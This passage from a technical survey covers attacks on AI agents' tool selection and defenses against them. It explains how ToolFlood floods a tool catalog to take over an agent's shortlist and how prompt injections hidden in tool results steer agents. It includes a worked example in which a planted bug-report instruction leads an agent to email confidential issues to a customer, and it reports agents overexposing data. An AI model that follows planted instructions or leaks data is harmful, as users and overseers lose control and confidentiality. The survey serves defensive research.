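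A model can't tell a perfect copy of a tool from the original by reading it. It can only guess or ask, so this case doesn't really test its judgment. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that each tool needs a link to a verified publisher, which the harness would have to supply.

### Filling the whole shortlist

Jawad and Brunel describe ToolFlood, an attack meant to leave no legitimate tools on the shortlist. They tested it on a catalog of 11,759 tools with a router that returned the five tools whose embeddings were closest to the request. They targeted ten tasks, including route planning and checking air quality. For each task, they used 100 sample requests to prepare the attack and 50 different ones to test it.

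On average, they added 145 tools, or 1.2% of the catalog. These tools took all five places on the shortlist for 91% of the test requests. GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini then chose one of the added tools for 95% to 96% of requests. This rate can exceed 91% because a model may pick an added tool even when some legitimate ones remain on the shortlist. In two other tests in the paper, with nearly the same settings, the added tools took all five places for 82% and 86% of requests, so 91% is at the high end.

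The number of added tools alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers added 200 tools that didn't target particular requests, those tools never filled a shortlist, and the models chose them for at most 1% of requests.

Results with fewer added tools are harder to interpret. In one comparison, 30 added tools filled the whole shortlist for 84% of requests, but in a breakdown by task, also with 30 added tools, the average was only 41%. Rates by task ranged from 16% for financial questions to 72% for air quality. Even so, the models chose an added tool about 79% of the time.

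A longer shortlist gives some protection if the attacker doesn't expect it. When the attacker planned for five places but the router returned ten, complete takeovers fell from 82% to 52%, and the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 80%. An attacker who planned for ten places could recover most of this loss, but needed 311 tools to do it.

### Why so few tools are enough

An embedding router returns the *k* tools nearest to the request, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Let *b* be the distance from the request to the nearest legitimate tool, and let *a* be the distance to the attacker's *k*th-nearest tool. The attacker takes the whole shortlist exactly when

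*a* < *b*.

Suppose the nearest legitimate tool to a user's request is `send_email`, at a distance of 0.40, and an outsider has added five tools at distances of 0.26, 0.28, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36. All five are nearer, so they fill a shortlist of five and exclude `send_email`. If `send_email` were at 0.30, it would come third and the model could still choose it.

Legitimate publishers leave this gap because they describe what their tools do, and users phrase their requests differently. Across the ten tasks, the average distance from a request to the nearest legitimate tool was between 0.36 and 0.54. Text that resembles the requests can be much closer. Requests for the same kind of task also lie near one another, so one tool can be close to several of them. Filling five places for each of 100 sample requests takes 500 placements, and the attack did this with 145 tools, which covered an average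 of at least three requests each.

Jawad and Brunel checked this explanation by varying how close the added tools had to be to the request. When five added tools were within a distance of 0.25, added tools always filled the whole shortlist. When the limit was 0.45, they filled it only 52% of the time, because the nearest legitimate tool was often within the limit too.

The weakness comes from ranking by distance, not from one particular embedding model. The attack worked against three other embedding models, including one trained specifically to find tools. Rewording the test requests barely changed how often the models chose an added tool.

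A model can decline to use any of the tools it sees, but this helps only a little. GPT-4o declined 7% of the time with 100 added tools, compared with 2% before the attack. Declining keeps the agent from calling a hostile tool, but the user's task still fails.

### What LLMCert-T measures

Yeon and colleagues built LLMCert-T to measure how their router and selector perform together when outsiders keep adding tools. The router shortlists ten tools for the selector. In each of ten rounds, a second language model uses the agent's last choice to write five new tools, which replace the previous five. The agent passes a trial only if it makes an acceptable choice in every round.

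Each trial uses one of five specifications, which differ in what they count as acceptable. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B over 1,000 trials per specification.

| Specification | What the added tools are like | What the agent must do | Upper bound on pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor Selection | They look more authoritative but can't do the job | Choose a suitable tool | 0.20 |
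| Top-N Saturation | They are near-copies that crowd the shortlist | Keep a suitable tool on the shortlist and choose it | 0.20 |
| Privilege Escalation | They ask for administrator rights | Choose a suitable tool within the user's rights | 0.65 |
| Abstention Trigger | Their descriptions contain warnings that may provoke a refusal | Choose a suitable tool instead of refusing | 0.73 |
| Intent Shifting | They do a related but different job | Choose a tool for the original request | 0.75 |

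The last column is a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true pass rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results. If the agent passes *x* of *n* trials, the 95% bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over *j* from 0 to *x*.

The left side is the probability of *x* or fewer passes when the true rate is *p*. In the Distractor Selection test, the agent passed about 180 of 1,000 trials, which gives a bound of about 0.20. If the true rate were higher than that, a result this low would occur less than 5% of the time.

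"One-sided" means the method gives an upper limit on the pass rate but no lower limit. A bound of 0.20 is strong evidence that the agent is unreliable under these conditions, but a bound of 0.75 is not evidence that it is reliable. The bound also applies only to the kind of tools the second model writes. A more skillful attacker could do more damage, and ordinary publishers would probably do less.

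The figure of 0.20 is also lower than it would be for a single choice, because one mistake in ten rounds fails the whole trial. The agent's 77% accuracy without added tools is for single choices, so it is fairer to compare it with the bound of 0.50 for one round of Distractor Selection. The rest of the drop comes from repetition and from feedback telling the second model what the agent had chosen. Without that feedback, the bound over a similar number of attempts was 0.37.

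Counting any mistake as a failure makes sense when a wrong call could delete data or reveal a password. When mistakes are harmless, the agent can try again. Allowing two retries, with the error message shown to the agent, raised the one-round bound from 0.50 to 0.70 for Distractor Selection and from 0.55 to 0.73 for Top-N Saturation.

### Retrieval failures and selection failures

In the Top-N Saturation test, the added tools pushed the right tool off the shortlist in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. The 89% figure is hard to reconcile with the test's design. Five added tools can fill only half of a ten-tool shortlist, so they can displace a legitimate tool only if it ranked sixth or lower among the others. Yet in one of the paper's examples, near-copies fill all ten places by the fifth round. The near-copies clearly did a lot of damage, but the 89% figure deserves less confidence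 than the 21%.

To separate the router's failures from the selector's, Yeon and colleagues reran Distractor Selection with a suitable tool guaranteed on every shortlist. If a shortlist had none, they replaced its lowest-ranked entry with the right tool. The agent then chose correctly 95% of the time when no tools had been added. With added tools, the guarantee raised the upper bound on its success rate over ten rounds from 0.20 to only 0.43, so the agent would still fail at least 57% of such trials.

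Fixing retrieval therefore helps, but many failures remain because they come from selection alone. In one example, a user wanted to book a meeting room, and the model chose a tool with "[official]" in its name over the real booking tool, although the chosen tool couldn't book anything. The result for Intent Shifting suggests that related tools without such labels misled the models much less often. The models usually identified a tool's purpose correctly, but they gave too much weight to claims about its status.

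### Defenses at the ranking stage

Jawad and Brunel tested six defenses against 100 added tools, with GPT-4o as the selector.

| Defense | Model chose an added tool | Added tools took all five places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama Prompt Guard, a filter for injected instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Combining embeddings with BM25 | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
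| Favoring variety among the tools | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

Prompt Guard had no effect because it detects instructions aimed at the model, and the added tools had ordinary descriptions. Removing duplicates did little because the descriptions differed. Favoring variety prevented the attacker's tools from filling the whole shortlist in many cases, but the router still picked the closest match first. That match was usually one of the attacker's tools, and the model often chose it.

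The cap of two tools per publisher worked best because it leaves at least three of the five places on the shortlist for other publishers. It halved the attack's success rate, but the test assumed that all the added tools came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill all five places, so the cap depends on new accounts being hard to create. It could also hurt legitimate work, because a task that needs three tools from the same issue tracker would always be missing one.

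The reputation test was also easier than real conditions, because it gave every legitimate tool a perfect score and every added tool a low one. A real system has no record for a new publisher, honest or not, so it would also rank useful new tools lower.

Defenses that examine the text have done poorly in other tests as well. Shi, Yuan and colleagues found that ToolHijacker still succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ, a method of training a model to keep trusted instructions separate from other text. They also tried filters based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, and one missed 86% of the attack descriptions written by a language model. Sneh and colleagues found that manipulated and honest descriptions had almost the same range of perplexity, although the manipulated ones tended to be longer.

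Rewriting every description in neutral language worked better. In the ToolTweak experiments, it cut the selection rate for tools with fixed praise from 89% to 23% with Grok 3 Mini, close to the 20% expected by chance. It was less effective against the revised descriptions, lowering their rate from 82% to 49% with DeepSeek Chat. When the attacker could practice against the defense, the rate rose back to 60%. The defense also leaves tool names unchanged, and these affect selection.

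Mo and colleagues added rules telling the agent to reject suspicious tools. The rules lowered the attack's success rate by up to 22 percentage points when the attacker knew nothing about the agent's work, but by less than 7 points when the attacker knew about it.

LLMCert-T reports similar results. The best of five defenses raised the bound from 0.20 to 0.30 for Distractor Selection and to 0.45 for Top-N Saturation. When the model writing the added tools was told which defense it faced, both bounds fell to 0.27 or below. A monitor for suspicious phrases did better on Privilege Escalation, raising the bound from 0.65 to 0.82. Limiting additions to one tool per round instead of five, with no other defense, raised the bounds to 0.39 for Distractor Selection and 0.47 for Top-N Saturation.

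### How exposed real catalogs are

These attacks work only if the router searches a catalog that outsiders can add to. They don't apply to a company whose gateway offers 30 tools that an administrator chose. An allow-list of approved servers, applied before ranking, also excludes tools from unapproved publishers. The risk is greatest for agents that search public registries for new tools as they work.

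The attackers in these tests also knew roughly what users would ask. Jawad and Brunel prepared ToolFlood with 100 sample requests for each task and tested it only on new requests for the same task. An attacker can easily guess how people ask for a weather forecast, but would find it harder to anticipate an unusual request inside a company.

The age of the models matters more for some results than for others. LLMCert-T's main results come from four open-weight selectors with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash only on tools written against those smaller models, and Gemini's bounds ranged from 0.40 to 0.55. Current models may be less influenced by labels like "official", and Claude Sonnet 5's requests for clarification suggest that some are more cautious. ToolFlood's results should depend much less on which model makes the choice, because even a better selector can't recover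 legitimate tools once the attacker's tools fill the whole shortlist.

Much less is known about vetted catalogs, which check publishers and review their submissions. Jawad and Brunel didn't test any, but treat them as harder to attack. They note that identity checks limit who can publish but don't affect where a description lands in the embedding space. A verified publisher could crowd a shortlist as an anonymous one could, though a catalog that knows who is responsible can remove the tools and ban the publisher.

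Attackers can also take over a publisher that a catalog already trusts, as has happened at npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their usual names. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Those releases carried valid proof of origin, so a check of the publisher's identity would have accepted them.

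Both incidents involved software packages, and neither attacker tried to manipulate a tool router. They show that an attacker can gain control of a trusted publisher's account, but they aren't evidence that anyone has flooded a tool catalog this way. If the catalog also capped the number of tools from each publisher, an attacker could not fill a shortlist with one stolen account.

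## Does a shorter tool list keep an agent from unsafe actions?

A short tool list stops many attacks that depend on a tool the task doesn't need, and developers sometimes treat it as a safety measure in itself. It does much less when an attacker can use the tools the task needs. A shortlist can also contain dangerous tools even if no outsider has tampered with it.

### The case for pruning

The argument for pruning is that an agent can't misuse a tool it can't call. If the agent in the running example can't call `delete_issue`, malicious text in a bug report can't make it delete an issue. A shorter list often saves tokens too, so pruning seems to add protection without a tradeoff.

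The argument fails if the software only hides the tool, as the cluster-management server did, because an attacker can include the tool's name in text the agent reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a planted instruction to call `read_calendar` and then `send_email`.

Pruning by relevance may also keep a dangerous tool, as when `delete_issue` ranked high in the running example. But attackers often want something unrelated to the user's task, and pruning helps in those cases because the tool the attack needs is likely to rank low and be removed.

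The tools left on a shorter list can often still do a lot of harm, because an agent that has to send or change something needs a tool that could send or change the wrong thing.

### AgentDojo's tool filter

AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in the data it reads. It has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. The researchers combined these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The attacker's text appears in something a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, and is worded as an important message from the user.

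Debenedetti and colleagues tested several defenses, including a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model uses the user's request to choose the tools the task requires from the full list, and the agent can then use only those. Text planted in that data can't influence the choice because the model has already made it. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the model might keep only the tool that reads email, so a planted instruction to send one can't succeed.

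With GPT-4o, the filter lowered the attack's success rate to 7.5%, compared with 47.7% for the same kind of attack without a defense. It worked well because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required changing or sending something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack.

The filter probably didn't make GPT-4o less likely to follow planted instructions that it still had the tools to carry out. If the filter stopped every attack that needed an extra tool and had no effect on the others, about 47.7% of the remaining 17% would succeed. That is 8% of all cases, which is close to the measured rate.

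Debenedetti and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. The model can't choose its tools in advance if the result of one call determines what it has to do next. And if an agent keeps its context from one task to the next, an attacker could plant instructions to wait until a later task provides the tool the attack needs.

The filter's effect on task completion varied greatly between models. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) recalculated the GPT-4o results from published logs of 76 tasks and found no drop in completed tasks. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found large drops with two other models.

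| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the filter | Tasks completed when not attacked, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7%, 6.5% | 67.1%, 69.7% |
| Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 1.5% | 66.3%, 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 2.1% | 59.8%, 42.3% |

The GPT-4o row covers one kind of attack and the other rows are averages over six, so the attack rates can't be compared between papers. Li and colleagues don't explain why tasks were lost. A likely reason is that a model can't recover a tool it wrongly left out at the start, so the number of tasks lost depends on how well it plans. The tool lists were fairly short, with 11 to 28 tools in each environment.

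### Permissions written for each task

Newer designs turn the model's plan into rules that other software enforces. In Shavit's version, gpt-5.2 reads the user's request and the tool catalog, then writes a plan that lists the permitted tools. The plan can also limit the tools' arguments and require some steps to come before others. Ordinary code checks each call against the plan in about six microseconds.

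In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The undefended agent sent the email, but the check blocks `send_email` because the plan includes only calendar and contact lookups.

Shavit applied several versions of the check to the GPT-4o logs. In the table, a harmless task counts as interrupted if the check blocked at least one of its calls or flagged one for review.

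| What the plan restricts | Attacks that reach a harmful step | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Tools, but not lookups of the user's own data | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments, but not those lookups | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| Tools, arguments and order, but not those lookups | 2.0% | 31.6% |

Allowing every lookup of the user's own data nearly halved the interruptions and let no more attacks through, because an attacker still had to change or send something to succeed. Extending the exemption to a tool that fetches web pages was unsafe. It raised the strictest version's attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%, because an agent can leak data through a web address, as in OpenAI's earlier example.

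The logs can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to carry out the attack or to finish the user's task. They also come from an old model. When Shavit ran 20 live attacks on gpt-5.2 with no defense, none succeeded.

That result shows that AgentDojo's 2024 attack text no longer works well on a newer model, but it doesn't show that the model resists attacks in general. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with carefully crafted attacks. These succeeded 91% of the time on average against agents that decide one step at a time and 79% of the time against agents that plan first.

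A plan that can't change may also block legitimate work. Li and colleagues let a separate model review requests for permissions the original plan omitted. When they turned the review off in a test with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defense.

The same trade-off appears when developers restrict an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 invented workplace tasks and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 for risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced the total weight by 27.9%. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

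But that measure also counts the removal of permissions the task needed, and 21% of the test tasks lost at least one needed permission. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions, the share was 11%, but Haiku granted unnecessary permissions more often. Noyan had required in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that most of the granted permissions be correct. Neither model met both requirements at any setting. The experiment measured which permissions the agents would receive and didn't test attacks.

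### When the task needs the dangerous tool

An agent asked to pay a bill needs a payment tool, and an attacker who changes the recipient doesn't need any other tool. Li and colleagues found that AgentDojo's tool filter was noticeably weaker against attacks of this kind than against attacks that needed an extra tool.

They also tested their own defense with individual parts removed. Without the checks on sensitive arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0% with Llama 3.3 70B, and the agent completed almost the same share of its tasks.

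In a separate banking test, permissions that named only a tool let through 89% of the unauthorized calls. Adding limits on where the arguments came from, when the agent could use the tool and how many times reduced this to 6%. Li and colleagues added attacks that specifically violated the timing and repetition limits, so the improvement might be smaller against other attacks.

Even a rule about arguments can fail if the user's request doesn't contain the correct value. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that writes a policy for each request and can update it as the agent works. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran this system on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the open-weight model gemma-4-26B. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved two requests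 to pay a bill. Neither request gave the recipient's account number, so a policy based on the request couldn't specify the correct account.

Updating the policy after the agent reads the bill might supply the number, but the bill could also contain an attacker's instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent may loosen its restrictions by mistake when tool results contain hostile text.

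Yu and colleagues instead derived fixed rules from a written policy. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. No payment reached the attacker's account, and the agent completed 70.8% of the tasks when it was not under attack. But the rule blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent redirected money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

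### Harmless tools that combine

Restricting each tool separately may not prevent harm from using several together. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that individual calls can look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe.

In the running example, suppose a customer can submit bug reports and the company's tracker also contains confidential security issues. The customer reports the frozen login page and adds an instruction to include a summary of all open security issues in any reply. The agent then does the following:

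1. It calls `search_issues`, finds the login report and reads the added instruction.
2. It calls `search_issues` again and finds the security issues, which the employee using the agent is allowed to read.
3. It calls `update_issue` and raises the login report's priority to urgent, as the employee asked.
4. It calls `send_email` and sends the customer a reply that contains the confidential summary.

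A perfect shortlist wouldn't prevent this, since the task needs all three tools. Restricting the recipient wouldn't help either, because the employee asked the agent to email the person who reported the issue. Only the second search and the content of the email are wrong.

One remedy is to forbid certain combinations of permissions, but forbidding `search_issues` together with `send_email` would make this task impossible. Noyan tested such prohibitions as a backup for when the model that predicts permissions fails. In three departments, the prohibitions removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. They had no measurable benefit when the model was working.

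Information-flow control is more precise because it restricts where data from a particular source may go. The tracker could mark security issues as internal, and the harness could then refuse to send customers anything based on them.

*APPA* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 720 attempts against a system of this kind. The system scored 64.2% to 76.7% on useful work, compared with 90.0% to 92.5% for versions without the restrictions. Attacks on the unrestricted versions succeeded 30.0% to 39.5% of the time.

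An agent can mishandle data even when nobody attacks it. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government institutes that test AI, ran three agents through realistic workplace scenarios. The agents often completed a task but read information they didn't need or disclosed information to the wrong people. No agent was fully correct and safe in every scenario.

### Shells and other general-purpose tools

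*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model chooses from the permission the system uses to carry it out. A shell command is one action, but it may be able to change files, start programs and connect to other machines.

An agent that keeps `shell` may not need the tools a developer removes. The table shows the access the agent would need to replace three of them.

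| Removed tool | How `shell` could replace it | What the shell would need |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_issue` | Send a deletion request to the tracker | Network access and a key that permits deletion |
| `search_docs` | Search the documents directly | Permission to read the files |
| `send_email` | Run a mail program | Access to a mail server |

What an agent can do depends on the access each tool has. A shell with no network access or useful credentials may be less dangerous than `send_email`, while a shell with an administrator's key can do more than all the other tools together. The same is true of code runners, browsers and database tools that accept any query. A developer should therefore list the effects an agent can have, such as deleting records or sending data outside the company, and check every tool for each effect.

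Pruning can increase the risk if it removes a narrow tool and leaves a general one. Without `update_issue`, the agent might change the issue's priority through the shell, where a mistake could affect much more than one issue. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes instructions for agents to prefer the tool with the fewest necessary permissions, and to try others at the same level before using a more powerful one. An agent can't follow these instructions if the router leaves out the less powerful tools.

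### Tools that reviewers don't see

A short opening list can also mislead safety reviewers, because it leaves out deferred tools. A reviewer who reads only the first request may conclude that an agent can't delete issues, even though it could find `delete_issue` with one search. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, found that only 30% of a coding agent's tools were visible at the start, although that figure comes from a single session.

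A router makes an agent's access harder to review because the tool list may be different for every request. A complete record of one session shows only the tools the router selected for that session. A reviewer also needs the full list of tools the agent could load, the permission rules and the credentials available to each tool. Logs of later searches and calls show which tools the agent found and used.

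### Handling visibility, permission and review separately

Developers can combine a shorter tool list with other protections. In *Filter the tools from MCP servers*, Fox (2025) gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub whose list contains four tools, all for listing or searching, and whose access token grants only the permissions those tools need. For agents that also have to make changes, Fox suggests asking a person to approve calls to the tools that make them.

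The filtered list shortens the prompt and keeps the agent from choosing an unnecessary tool. The GitHub token's limited permissions still restrict what the agent can do if the filter fails, or if the agent uses that token to reach GitHub through a shell.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) separated the effect of limited credentials from the model's choices by recording each call a model made and submitting it twice, once with broad credentials and once with credentials limited to the task. With broad credentials, 8.9% to 37.8% of the valid decisions made under attack led to harmful actions, depending on the model, while none did with limited credentials. Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for every task, so a system that has to work them out could do worse.

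Limited credentials wouldn't stop the agent in the running example from emailing confidential information to the customer, because the task requires it to read issues and send email. A person who reviewed the message before the agent sent it could notice the problem, but only if the approval prompt showed the recipient and the full text. A prompt that named only `send_email` would look normal.

Reviewing every call would take a lot of time, and users may start approving calls without reading them. Shavit instead sent only the calls that broke the plan to a second model, gpt-5.2. In the version that restricted tools and arguments but allowed lookups, this reviewer approved 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. It couldn't see the tools' results, which protected it from instructions planted there but also kept it from checking where an argument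 came from.
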